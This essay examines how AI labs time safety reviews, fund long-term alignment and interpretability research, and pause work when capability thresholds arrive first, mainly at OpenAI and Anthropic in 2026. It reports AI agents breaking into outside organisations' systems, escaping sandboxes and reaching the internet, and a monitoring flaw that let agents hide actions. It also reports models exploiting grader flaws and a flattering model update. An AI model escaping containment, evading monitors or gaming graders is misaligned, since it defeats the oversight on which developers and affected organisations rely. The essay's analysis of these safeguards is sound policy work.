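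Another problem with separating reviews from releases is that the reviews can arrive late. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and published its sabotage report on the model on 11 February. METR (2026) reviewed the report on 12 March, five weeks after the release. In May, METR (2026) found that another part of Anthropic's February assessment, on the risks of automated research, didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR thought that a staff survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that neither the assessment nor the review applied to Claude Mythos Preview, a newer and more capable model.

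The next round took longer. Anthropic's August report covered its models as of 15 July. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models had been low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed an early-warning threshold. That finding came 16 weeks after the date it concerned, too late to give anyone extra time to prepare, though it can still improve the next assessment.

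A lab needs both release gates and periodic reviews. A gate can stop a particular model before customers get it, and a review can cover models that never reach the gate. The review works as a warning only if it takes less time than the company needs to build its next model. That probably requires evaluators who are already inside the company when the model appears.

### Legal deadlines

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires a developer to publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys a new or substantially changed frontier model. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-4o 87 days after launch, and the law doesn't allow such a delay for the transparency report on a model it covers.

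SB 53 also covers models used only inside the company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers must send California's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public doesn't see these summaries. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours for safety incidents.

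The EU code requires a report on each model when the model goes on the European market, and further reviews after that. OpenAI's framework commits the company to deciding every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models. OpenAI won't consider an update necessary if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code, or if the company plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.

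The last exception could apply often. If OpenAI released a more capable model every two months, about half of all review dates would fall within a month of the next release. The exception avoids duplicate work, since the new model will get its own report, but customers may keep using the old model long after the new one is released.

All these laws set deadlines for documents, but only the EU code also gives a figure for how long testing should take. A company can publish its report on launch day whether it tested for one week or ten. If the launch date is fixed, a deadline for the report may take time away from testing, because the same people often run the tests and write the report.

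Governments can also restrict who gets a model at launch. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 to about 20 approved organizations at the US government's request, as *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports. The same month, the government let Anthropic offer Claude Mythos 5 again to about 100 companies and agencies, two weeks after forcing the company to suspend the model for everyone. A limited launch could give outside testers the weeks they lack, if companies let them keep testing and act on the results before releasing the model widely.

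## How is research that yields no product scheduled?

Testers finish their work because a launch depends on it. Research on how people could supervise a model far more capable than any that exists has no such deadline. It might pay off in five years or never, and meanwhile it needs the same chips and researchers as the next model.

### How the work gets postponed

A company can postpone long-term research for too long without ever deciding against it. Suppose the company divides up its chips every quarter, and a research project needs eight quarters of work to produce a result the company will need in twelve. The company can postpone the project four times without harm, whereas taking chips from the next model would delay a launch. A fifth postponement makes the result late, but the people in the budget meeting still see a choice between a launch this quarter and a result two years away.

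Nobody knows whether the result is due in eight quarters or sixteen, so it's impossible to tell which postponement caused the harm. A public deadline doesn't always prevent postponement. Anthropic, for example, moved its deadline for a mock secure research environment to free resources for ordinary security work.

### Superalignment

OpenAI tried to protect this kind of research by promising resources in advance. *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and then chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Its goal was to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, within four years. OpenAI thought such AI could arrive before 2030. It conceded that existing alignment methods wouldn't work on superintelligence, because they depend on people being able to judge what a model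 does.

The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then use huge amounts of compute to scale up its work. To trust that system, the team first needed ways for AI to help people evaluate work too difficult to check alone. It also wanted automated searches for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside the model. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them. OpenAI said a solution would have to include evidence that convinced other researchers.

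OpenAI pledged its Superalignment team 20% of the compute the company had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, but dissolved the team in May 2024. About half a dozen anonymous sources cited in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) said that the team never received that compute. OpenAI gave it a far smaller amount through a budget that the company reassesses every quarter, and executives routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between budget meetings.

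The pledge was so vague that nobody could say how much the team should have had by then. According to one of Kahn's sources, OpenAI never explained which schedule it had in mind. If the compute secured by July 2023 is 100 units, three possible readings give very different amounts:

| Reading of the pledge | Units due after ten months |
|---|---|
| 20 units a year for four years | About 17 |
| 5 units a year for four years | About 4 |
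| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 in the fourth | Under 1 |

The sources agreed that the team never had anything close to 20%. That alone doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because on two of these readings the team wasn't yet due that much. The refusals are better evidence, since they show that the team wanted more compute and couldn't get it. A company can also put off fulfilling a pledge of this kind until the pledge's last year, and this team was disbanded within the first year.

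OpenAI could also read its promise more broadly. It had pledged the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence and expected many teams to contribute. In the summer of 2024, Altman went further, describing the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the whole company. That could include filters and release tests, which launches already depended on.

Explaining his resignation at the time, Leike wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. OODA Loop also quotes him as saying he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time".

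Five of Kahn's sources agreed with Leike about the compute shortage and said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, fired Altman and then had to take him back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its share. If they are right, the team's resources depended on one executive's standing. A sixth source said the shortage had existed from the beginning, which would mean that even a cofounder in charge couldn't secure enough compute.

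In December 2023 the team did publish experiments in which a weaker model successfully supervised a stronger one. But a source told Kahn that the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

OpenAI didn't answer Kahn's questions. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike publicly and promised to keep raising the standard of safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". They called for rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop". Kahn took this to mean more testing of models in development and less theoretical work on how to make future ones safe. Testing current models is valuable, but OpenAI had created Superalignment to supplement that work.

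### What came after the team

OpenAI moved the team's remaining staff, about 25 people, to other groups. Goldman (2024) relays a Bloomberg report that the company would fold the team into its broader research. Many people left instead. Fortune (2024) listed eight further departures by August, including the cofounder John Schulman and Collin Burns, the lead author of the December paper. Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor, where researchers have since had AI agents work on the same problem of weak models supervising strong ones.

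OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff several times since. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, the company lost its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader resigned, and disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes the Mission Alignment team as seven people whose job was to promote the company's mission of making sure advanced AI benefits everyone, so The Next Web seems wrong to call it Superalignment's successor.

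The Alignment Science team is closer to Superalignment in subject. In a job advert, OpenAI says the team works on methods that keep models honest and faithful to what users want as they become more capable. One project trains models to follow their answers with "confessions", which report whether they cheated or made something up. The team is supposed to publish its research and get promising methods into the models OpenAI releases.

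The idea of an automated alignment researcher has also returned in a different form. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) says that OpenAI is building an automated AI researcher and intends to work with it on alignment. He thinks the company could make its models better at mathematics research if it tried, but says it gives this less priority because self-improving AI and automated alignment research are more urgent. But the planned system is a general AI researcher, so it could speed up capabilities research as well as alignment research.

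Superalignment's four years end in July 2027. In September 2026, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He also thought a satisfactory theory of how models apply what they learned in training to new situations was unlikely to come soon without help from more powerful AI. So OpenAI will probably miss the original goal by a wide margin.

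### Interpretability by 2027

Anthropic has set a target date for exploratory research too. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wrote in April 2025 that the company wanted interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He hoped it would eventually work like a brain scan, showing whether a model tends to lie or seek power and where its defences against jailbreaks are weak. Developers would scan a model, try to fix the problems they found, and scan it again.

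Amodei said he would bet strongly on a reliable scan of even very advanced AI within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. But he also thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. On those estimates, the full method would come at least three years after such AI. He hoped that American export controls on chips might create a lead of one or two years over China, part of which could go to interpretability, but even the whole lead wouldn't close the gap. The 2027 goal seems to be based more on when Anthropic might need the technique than on how long the research should take.

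Much work remained. Researchers had used sparse autoencoders to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. A feature corresponds to a concept, such as hedging or music that expresses discontent. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, so the researchers had found perhaps 3% of them. They also expected there to be millions of circuits, through which features combine into steps of reasoning, but had traced only a few, mostly by hand.

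By late 2026, interpretability had become useful in several narrower ways. Anthropic uses it in audits and, as a linear probe, in its least compute-intensive weapons filter, while OpenAI uses it in live monitoring. These uses are advances on 2025, but they fall short of the scan that Amodei described. Pachocki still compares the field to neuroscience, where researchers understand small mechanisms but not the behaviour of the whole brain.

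It is hard to say whether Anthropic will meet the goal. "By 2027" could mean the start of the year, which is weeks away, or the end, which is about 13 months away. "Most" is even harder to judge, because a lab doesn't know how many problems a real model has. If it finds 40, that is most of them if the model has 50, but few of them if it has 500.

### Google DeepMind changes direction

A month before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would put less effort into sparse autoencoders. The team had tested them on a practical task: detecting harmful user requests from a model's internal activity. Some requests used phrasing absent from the detectors' training data. A plain linear probe did almost perfectly, while detectors built on the autoencoders' features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar phrasing.

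The result mattered because the probe is far simpler and needs far fewer resources. A lab should want a good reason to keep funding a more elaborate tool that loses to it on a real task. Later in 2025 the team went further and stopped treating the complete reverse-engineering of models as its main aim, preferring projects where it could measure progress against a concrete safety problem.

This is a sensible way to manage research that has no launch date. The comparison with a simple method forced a decision about whether to continue, as a deadline would. Ord's point about the value of learning early that a field is heading the wrong way also applies here.

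But the test was also somewhat unfair to sparse autoencoders. A linear probe can only find things researchers already have labelled examples of, such as harmful requests. Sparse autoencoders may help find problems that nobody thought to look for, as they did when Anthropic's auditors searched for a hidden objective. Google DeepMind's team accepted that the tools might still be useful for such exploration. If a lab funds only work that beats a baseline on a known task, it will tend to neglect unknown problems, which are harder to measure and possibly more dangerous.

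### Reserved compute and separate teams

A lab that wants to protect long-term research can set compute aside for it. Superalignment, the main test of this, went badly, but its pledge was especially weak. A stronger pledge would name an amount for each quarter and let someone outside the budget process check it. In the eight-quarter example, the company would then notice the first missed quarter instead of finding out in the fifth.

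OpenAI did find compute for safety later. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports the cost of the monitoring that the company expanded after the Hugging Face breach. The figure resembles the one in the 2023 pledge, but it is a share of the compute that the monitored models use, so the two aren't directly comparable. By then, OpenAI had decided not to run its most capable models without the monitoring, whereas it could still run them without doing research on future models.

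A lab also has to decide whether its safety researchers should form a separate team. Such a team can keep working on distant problems while everyone else prepares a launch, but it may have little influence and may lose its budget when the executive who supports it leaves. When OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under one vice-president in 2026, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that safety staff would have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Critics, including some who spoke to The Next Web, argued that a team reporting to the head of research has less power to stop a product.

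Both sides had made similar arguments after Superalignment ended. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority, though the headline suggested a case for the reorganization.

The evidence for embedding researchers is mixed. Pachocki says GPT-6 Astra was the first model to benefit from alignment advances OpenAI had long been working on, and that it was significantly better aligned than its predecessor. That suggests long-running research can reach a product in an integrated organisation. But Astra was also harder to monitor, and the next version did worse on alignment. Embedding probably helps finished methods get used, but it does less for a project three years from a usable method, because nearby colleagues will always have more urgent requests. Urgent needs can also pull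 staff towards safety, as when Anthropic moved product engineers to security work.

OpenAI is now trying a variation in which outside researchers work inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) lists Goodfire as a participant and sets out rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Goodfire will publish what it learns, according to ITPro. An outside firm that specialises in interpretability has no reason to drop the subject when OpenAI is short of staff before a launch. But it depends on OpenAI for access, and the first assessments have only just begun.

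### A company with nothing to sell

In June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever cofounded Safe Superintelligence Inc., which planned to release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence. The founders argued that this would shield their work from short-term commercial pressure. Investors put in $1 billion in September 2024 and another $2 billion by the following April, at a valuation of $32 billion.

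In a November 2025 interview, Sutskever argued that his company's money went further than it seemed. Bigger companies have to spend much of their compute on serving customers, and much of their staff's time on product features and sales. He said that what they have left for research is closer to what his own company has. If a lab had ten times his company's compute but spent 80% of it on customers and products, it would have only twice his company's total left for research.

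The company has shown that investors will fund a lab without products. It has published so little that outsiders can't tell whether it does better safety research than labs with products, or how much of its research concerns safety. Its investors expect a return eventually, so the commercial pressure may only be postponed. One cofounder, Daniel Gross, left for Meta in 2025.

Sutskever had become less sure of the plan by the time of the interview. He still saw value in staying out of the market, but thought the company might release something earlier if superintelligence took a long time to build. He also saw value in letting people see powerful AI and in learning from its gradual release. OpenAI's experience with its long-running agents supports the case for gradual release, since limited use revealed failures that no test had covered and that a company with no users has to find another way.

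### Public and charitable money

Governments and charities can pay for research that no company needs for its next launch. The UK's AI Security Institute announced the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from an international group of public bodies, charities and companies. The project offered grants of up to £1 million, and Amazon's cloud business contributed computing power. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and the institute had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries.

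The fund supports subjects that a product team would be unlikely to choose, such as what complexity theory can prove about supervising a stronger system. Interpretability also suits this kind of funding. Amodei said it had the flavour of basic science and thought researchers could study many parts of it without huge computing resources.

It is too early to judge the results. If the institute spent the whole £27 million on the first 60 projects, each would get £450,000 on average. The total is a little over 1% of what investors gave Safe Superintelligence. About seven months passed between the announcement and the first awards, and if time horizons double every four months, they grow more than threefold in that time. An experiment on the latest model would probably be less useful after that delay, so grants like these are better suited to work that may stay just as useful, such as a theorem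 about supervision.

OpenAI and Anthropic are among the supporters, so the money isn't fully independent of the labs. But once a researcher has a two-year grant, a lab can't take back the compute at its next quarterly budget meeting.

### Safety research that improves products

Some people expect safety research to pay for itself. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Leike and Amodei, wanted to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which was closer to a backflip. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these answers.

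The method trains a second model, the reward model, to predict people's choices. In its standard form:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r is the reward model's score for each option. If A scores 2 points higher than B, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 88% of the time. The main model then learns by trial and error to produce outputs with high scores.

OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. It released ChatGPT that November. The technique began partly as safety research, but it became commercially valuable, and labs have readily funded it since.

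Pachocki thinks the pattern is general. He describes concrete progress on alignment and monitoring as "very intertwined" with progress in AI as a whole. He gives the example of monitoring written reasoning, which became possible only when OpenAI built models that reason in writing. Similarly, Fortune (2026) reports that many of the steps Anthropic took against catastrophic risks also made its models more reliable and easier to control, which business customers want. Amodei hoped to sell interpretability too, for example where the law requires a lender to explain a mortgage decision. He used this to press competitors, telling them to invest in interpretability themselves if they didn't want Anthropic to have the advantage.

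The objection is that customers pay to fix only the problems they notice. Human feedback shows this limit as well as the benefits of commercial demand. In its Superalignment announcement, OpenAI said the method wouldn't work on superintelligence, because people can't reward good behaviour they can't recognise. Companies developed the technique very quickly for chatbots, but had no commercial reason to develop a replacement for systems that didn't exist.

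Customers can also reward bad behaviour in a model. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it too eager to flatter people. Small-scale trials had suggested that users liked the new version, and OpenAI gave that result more weight than the concerns of some expert testers, who had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company withdrew the update within days, once the problem had become embarrassing. It later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the flattery.

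Pachocki's distinction between goal alignment and value alignment helps show where the overlap ends. Goal alignment is whether a model tries to do what someone asked, and he calls it extremely relevant in practice. Value alignment, which he considers more important in the long term, is whether the model holds to good principles in unfamiliar situations, even when it thinks nobody is watching. Customers will complain on the first day about a model that ignores instructions, but a model that misbehaves only when it is confident of not getting caught will draw no complaints.

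The overlap has grown since models started working on their own for days, because a customer's agent that breaks into another company's network is a commercial disaster as well as a safety failure. A company can also increase the overlap by changing its rules. OpenAI says that requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training has slowed its releases, which gives product managers a reason to want better alignment research. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. If he is right, it will be easier to get compute for monitoring research.

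OpenAI once acted on this kind of argument well before it had to. When it released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in 2024, it hid the model's full written reasoning from users. According to Pachocki, the main purpose was to keep that reasoning useful for monitoring, though hiding it also had a commercial benefit because it stopped competitors from training their models on it. The decision also took very little compute. Research that needs thousands of chips for years and has no secondary benefit to the business is much harder to protect.

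## What happens when a threshold arrives before the safeguards?

If a lab keeps postponing safety research, the research may be unfinished when a model that needs it arrives. The lab then has four options: delay the model, restrict who can use it, lower the requirement, or get its rivals to slow down too. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic between them used the first three options and campaigned for the fourth.

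### What each option costs

A delay reduces sales, leaves staff and chips idle and gives competitors time to catch up. A leading model typically keeps its place for only about seven weeks, so a month's delay could use up more than half of that. When OpenAI announced a pause in August, PYMNTS expressed the worry about competitors in its headline, *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

Restricting access to a model lets its developer keep some of the revenue but shifts part of the burden to customers. People who defend computer networks need many of the same abilities as people who attack them, so a filter that stops attackers also hinders defenders. Restricting customer access also doesn't prevent a model from breaking out of its test environment before release.

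Lowering the requirement has no immediate downside for the company. Anthropic did this when it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard and later when it dropped its general promise to pause. OpenAI's framework permits it if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar protections. The company takes on the risk the requirement was meant to prevent, but the harm may never happen, so this option is tempting when a launch is waiting.

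If companies agreed to slow down together, none would lose ground to the others. But this works only among companies that join the agreement and keep to it, and a company that already has a dangerous model can't wait months for negotiations.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI had to deal with the Hugging Face breach in July and, at the same time, with its newer model Astra, which turned out to be much better at hacking than the model before it. Astra was not involved in the breach.

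| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 7 August | OpenAI finds that Astra may be Critical for cyberattacks |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and says its largest planned run remains on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the largest run |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra as Critical |
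| 3 September | OpenAI begins a limited release of Astra |
| 20 September | A research model in training reaches the internet, and OpenAI stops training its most capable models |
| Late September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training |

OpenAI took 25 days to decide whether Astra had crossed the threshold. It ran the model on a benchmark that requires turning known security flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%. Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, so the company built another test from 20 serious flaws that became known more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. Experts also watched it take over a well-protected browser and gain full control of a well-protected operating system.

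Before that result came in, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools, as soon as it had the early finding of 7 August. This was sensible, because an unmonitored model could do damage during the weeks that a proper assessment takes.

The release came 27 days after the early finding. Some of that time would have gone into ordinary launch work, so the delay to the product was probably shorter.

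### What OpenAI built during the delay

Help Net Security reports that after the breach, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on any work that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. OpenAI then set up a more restricted way to run code and reviewed workloads one at a time before letting them restart. Engineers isolated untrusted code more strictly, cut back permanent access rights and removed shared services that an agent might attack. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads still had to be moved to the new environments.

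OpenAI also trained its most capable models to be more honest about what they had done and to stop exploiting flaws in their graders. It improved the reward models used in this training so that they would catch unsafe behaviour in more kinds of task.

For the public release, OpenAI worked on the model's refusals. On OpenAI's set of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and later checks provide further protection when the model fails to refuse. OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned a programme for defenders later. It warned other customers that the safeguards would sometimes stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security.

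Little of this needed a scientific discovery. Isolation, access rights and logs are normal security engineering, and OpenAI already had monitors. Based on tests it ran after the Hugging Face breach, the company believes the safeguards its public products had in July would have prevented it. If so, the breach happened because OpenAI hadn't applied its existing safeguards where its agents were working.

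Testers have a reason to switch some protections off, since a filter that blocks hacking also hides how well a model can hack. But a monitor can raise an alarm without blocking anything. OpenAI later ran a test this way, with its safeguards set to observe only. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that led to the breach and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the targets in 56% of tests that simulated the original conditions, and Astra never did. The improvement is large, but OpenAI had trained Astra to respect security restrictions, and a test built from one known incident can't show how a model will behave in the next one.

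### The cost of being late

If monitoring adds roughly 20% overhead, a lab with 1,200 chips for running its models would use 1,000 for the models and 200 for the monitors, so it would get a sixth less work done. A batch of experiments that took ten weeks without monitoring would take twelve.

OpenAI would have faced that burden even if the monitoring had been ready in June, but its lateness added others. A lab that rebuilds its research environment before a breach needs only the engineers' time, because training can continue. After a breach, the lab has to pause its largest training run while the engineers do the same work. OpenAI said that meeting the new standards had caused significant costs and delays to its frontier research.

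Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports Brockman's statement that OpenAI also paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a security sprint and assigned the engineers to secure its systems with the help of AI models. Safety research was also disrupted, because it runs on the same clusters as everything else. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work first priority for the new environments, but that work still had to wait.

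Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research, says in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* that the company is committed to higher safety standards as capabilities advance, even when those standards affect the pace of its internal development.

### The September pause

The August repairs failed on 20 September, when the research model reached the internet 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

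During an 11-day pause in frontier model training over security concerns, OpenAI used teams of AI agents to attack its own defences. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services, according to company findings quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. They used these to escape their sandboxes, move between systems, reach the live internet and communicate across barriers meant to keep them apart. OpenAI made repairs and restarted training on 1 October.

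OpenAI found the exercise somewhat reassuring because it revealed no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit without its monitors noticing. There could still be routes that take some skill, or easy routes that the monitors would detect, and a detected escape is tolerable only if someone can stop it before it does harm.

OpenAI has since worked on stopping models faster. According to IT之家, OpenAI's November account of its safeguards describes a system called Control Room, which can halt further output from a research workload within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research team building its own off switch. Frontier training environments also no longer have live internet access.

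The decision is now the slow part, since OpenAI's August targets allow up to an hour to raise and check an alert. A 35-second switch adds about 1% to that hour. An agent can do a lot in an hour, so automatic pauses like those OpenAI proposed in its safety-case guidelines would probably help more than a faster switch.

Outside checks of the repairs are incomplete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found several further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this by 22 October.

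The public learned of the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. By then OpenAI had also told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. It kept releasing products, and its *Safety* news page lists GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, under 5 November.

Before releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI tested its alignment and shelved it because it did worse than its predecessor. Of OpenAI's delays in 2026, this one comes closest to a release gate working as its designers intended.

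### Anthropic's halts

That summer, Anthropic's own models entered outside organizations' systems during tests. Anthropic, too, halted evaluations and some of its training environments, and it moved about 150 product engineers to safety and security.

Extra engineers can review code, tighten access rights and add logging in parallel, but they can't do much to speed up research whose steps must be done in order. Both companies therefore had a quick way to finish their security work, to the detriment of their products, but no quick way to finish the research.

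The six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November was better timed than OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic delayed pretraining, so for those six weeks it had no new weights to guard and no new model that could escape. OpenAI still had to contain Astra after deciding not to release it.

### Did the system work?

The labs present the pauses as fulfilling a commitment. In EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, Altman says the August pause followed from OpenAI's commitment to step in when its models' capabilities begin to outrun its ability to make them safe. The company stopped valuable work twice and held its largest run until it had met new requirements. Sceptics of voluntary policies could reasonably have doubted that any leading lab would do this while competing with others.

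Critics argue that the safeguards should already have been in place, a case made most forcefully in California's lawsuit. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general describes the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The state will have to prove that, but the dates alone support part of the criticism. OpenAI released its first model rated High for cyberattacks in February, five months before the breach, and its own rules required security controls during the development of such models. By July, OpenAI could hardly have been surprised that agents with those skills might attack the barriers around a test environment.

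OpenAI was also late with Astra by the standard of its own Preparedness Framework, which requires a Critical model to have safeguards during development. The model already existed when OpenAI made the early finding, and some of the required protections came afterwards. OpenAI could not have known in advance exactly when a model would become Critical, but it needed a margin for that uncertainty and had none.

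Every delay except GPT-6.1 Astra's, which had no announced end, lasted between 11 days and six weeks. That is long enough to rebuild a network or extend a monitor that already works. Protecting against the best-resourced states could take years, and so could developing a reliable way to detect a scheming model. No lab has yet had to choose between releasing a model and waiting that long.

### Slowing down together

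Labs that slow down together would lose less ground during a long delay, but a lab that keeps going could still overtake them. If two labs are level and a third is eight weeks behind, a leader that pauses alone for six weeks falls six weeks behind the other leader. If both leaders pause for six weeks, they stay level and the third lab is still two weeks behind. If they pause for twelve weeks, the third lab is four weeks ahead. An agreement therefore gives its members about as much time as their lead over the most advanced lab that refuses to join.

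In September, OpenAI publicly called for common standards for when labs should slow or stop development. Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, argued in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that safety should come first if labs can't meet a safety standard without slowing the growth of capabilities. He wanted mandatory national rules for the handful of labs with the most capable models, and voluntary standards in the meantime. He thought monitoring was the most urgent place to start.

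Three days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. Anthropic also pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies had been talking before the essay appeared. OpenAI confirmed this work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

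Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an industry body with the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) says the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. They are modeling it on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) adds that the labs first wanted federal oversight and that the body's enforcement powers remain undefined.

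*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the duties of the AI safety body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are working to set up. The body would support outside testing before deployment, write rules for reporting incidents, specify how labs should carry out their existing safety promises, and certify auditors. Its founders had not decided whether it would test models itself or leave that to the US government's testing centre, which some of them think has too few resources.

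Under those duties, a lab could pass every test, report every incident and hire a certified auditor while still training its next model as fast as it liked. The standards would still help, because companies can't agree to stop at a threshold until they measure it in the same way. OpenAI's proposal of 30 November goes further by making progress past each threshold conditional on safeguards. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI has promised to publish its models' perplexity scores over time for this purpose, although they are commercially sensitive.

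李 reports that critics fear the standards body could become a barrier to entry, with the three largest labs writing the rules without smaller competitors or open-source developers. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier industry group, doubted that such bodies solve much and suspected that companies and policymakers sometimes create them to be seen responding. Bill Gates has said that self-regulation isn't enough for AI.

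The gap in membership matters as much for pacing. The founders don't expect to assess Meta or most open-source developers at first, though they could add them later if their models become capable enough. Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the White House's earlier plan for a joint regulator, which then stalled. Meta could be the third lab in the three-lab example.

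Each member would also need to know that the others had stopped. OpenAI didn't announce its October restart for three weeks, so a rival relying on public statements would have thought the pause was still in effect. Evaluators inside the labs could solve this if they had enough access. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, and METR is to examine alignment and monitoring on the company's largest reinforcement learning run.

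Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Apollo Research, for example, will send a team of six to OpenAI for four months to look for evidence that models have tried to subvert their developers or that training encouraged them to. OpenAI can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but Apollo can't publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Those terms are reasonable for a study of one company, but an agreement to pause would need somebody who could tell other labs, within days, that training had restarted.

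Governments could impose a slowdown that companies can't organize themselves. California's governor published recommendations on 18 November that would let the state order the emergency shutdown of a model and cap the use of AI to build its successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). These are proposals, and one state's cap would not bind developers elsewhere.

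International and federal agreements so far contain weaker commitments. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* describes a declaration in which six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promise early warnings, some independent testing and shutdowns when systems go wrong. The United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed it, and nobody has explained how to enforce it.

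Meta and Nvidia joined a separate accord with the White House, along with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the accord's first deadlines. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The accord has the broadest membership among leading American companies, but its deadlines cover auditors and controls, and none would require a company to hold back a model.

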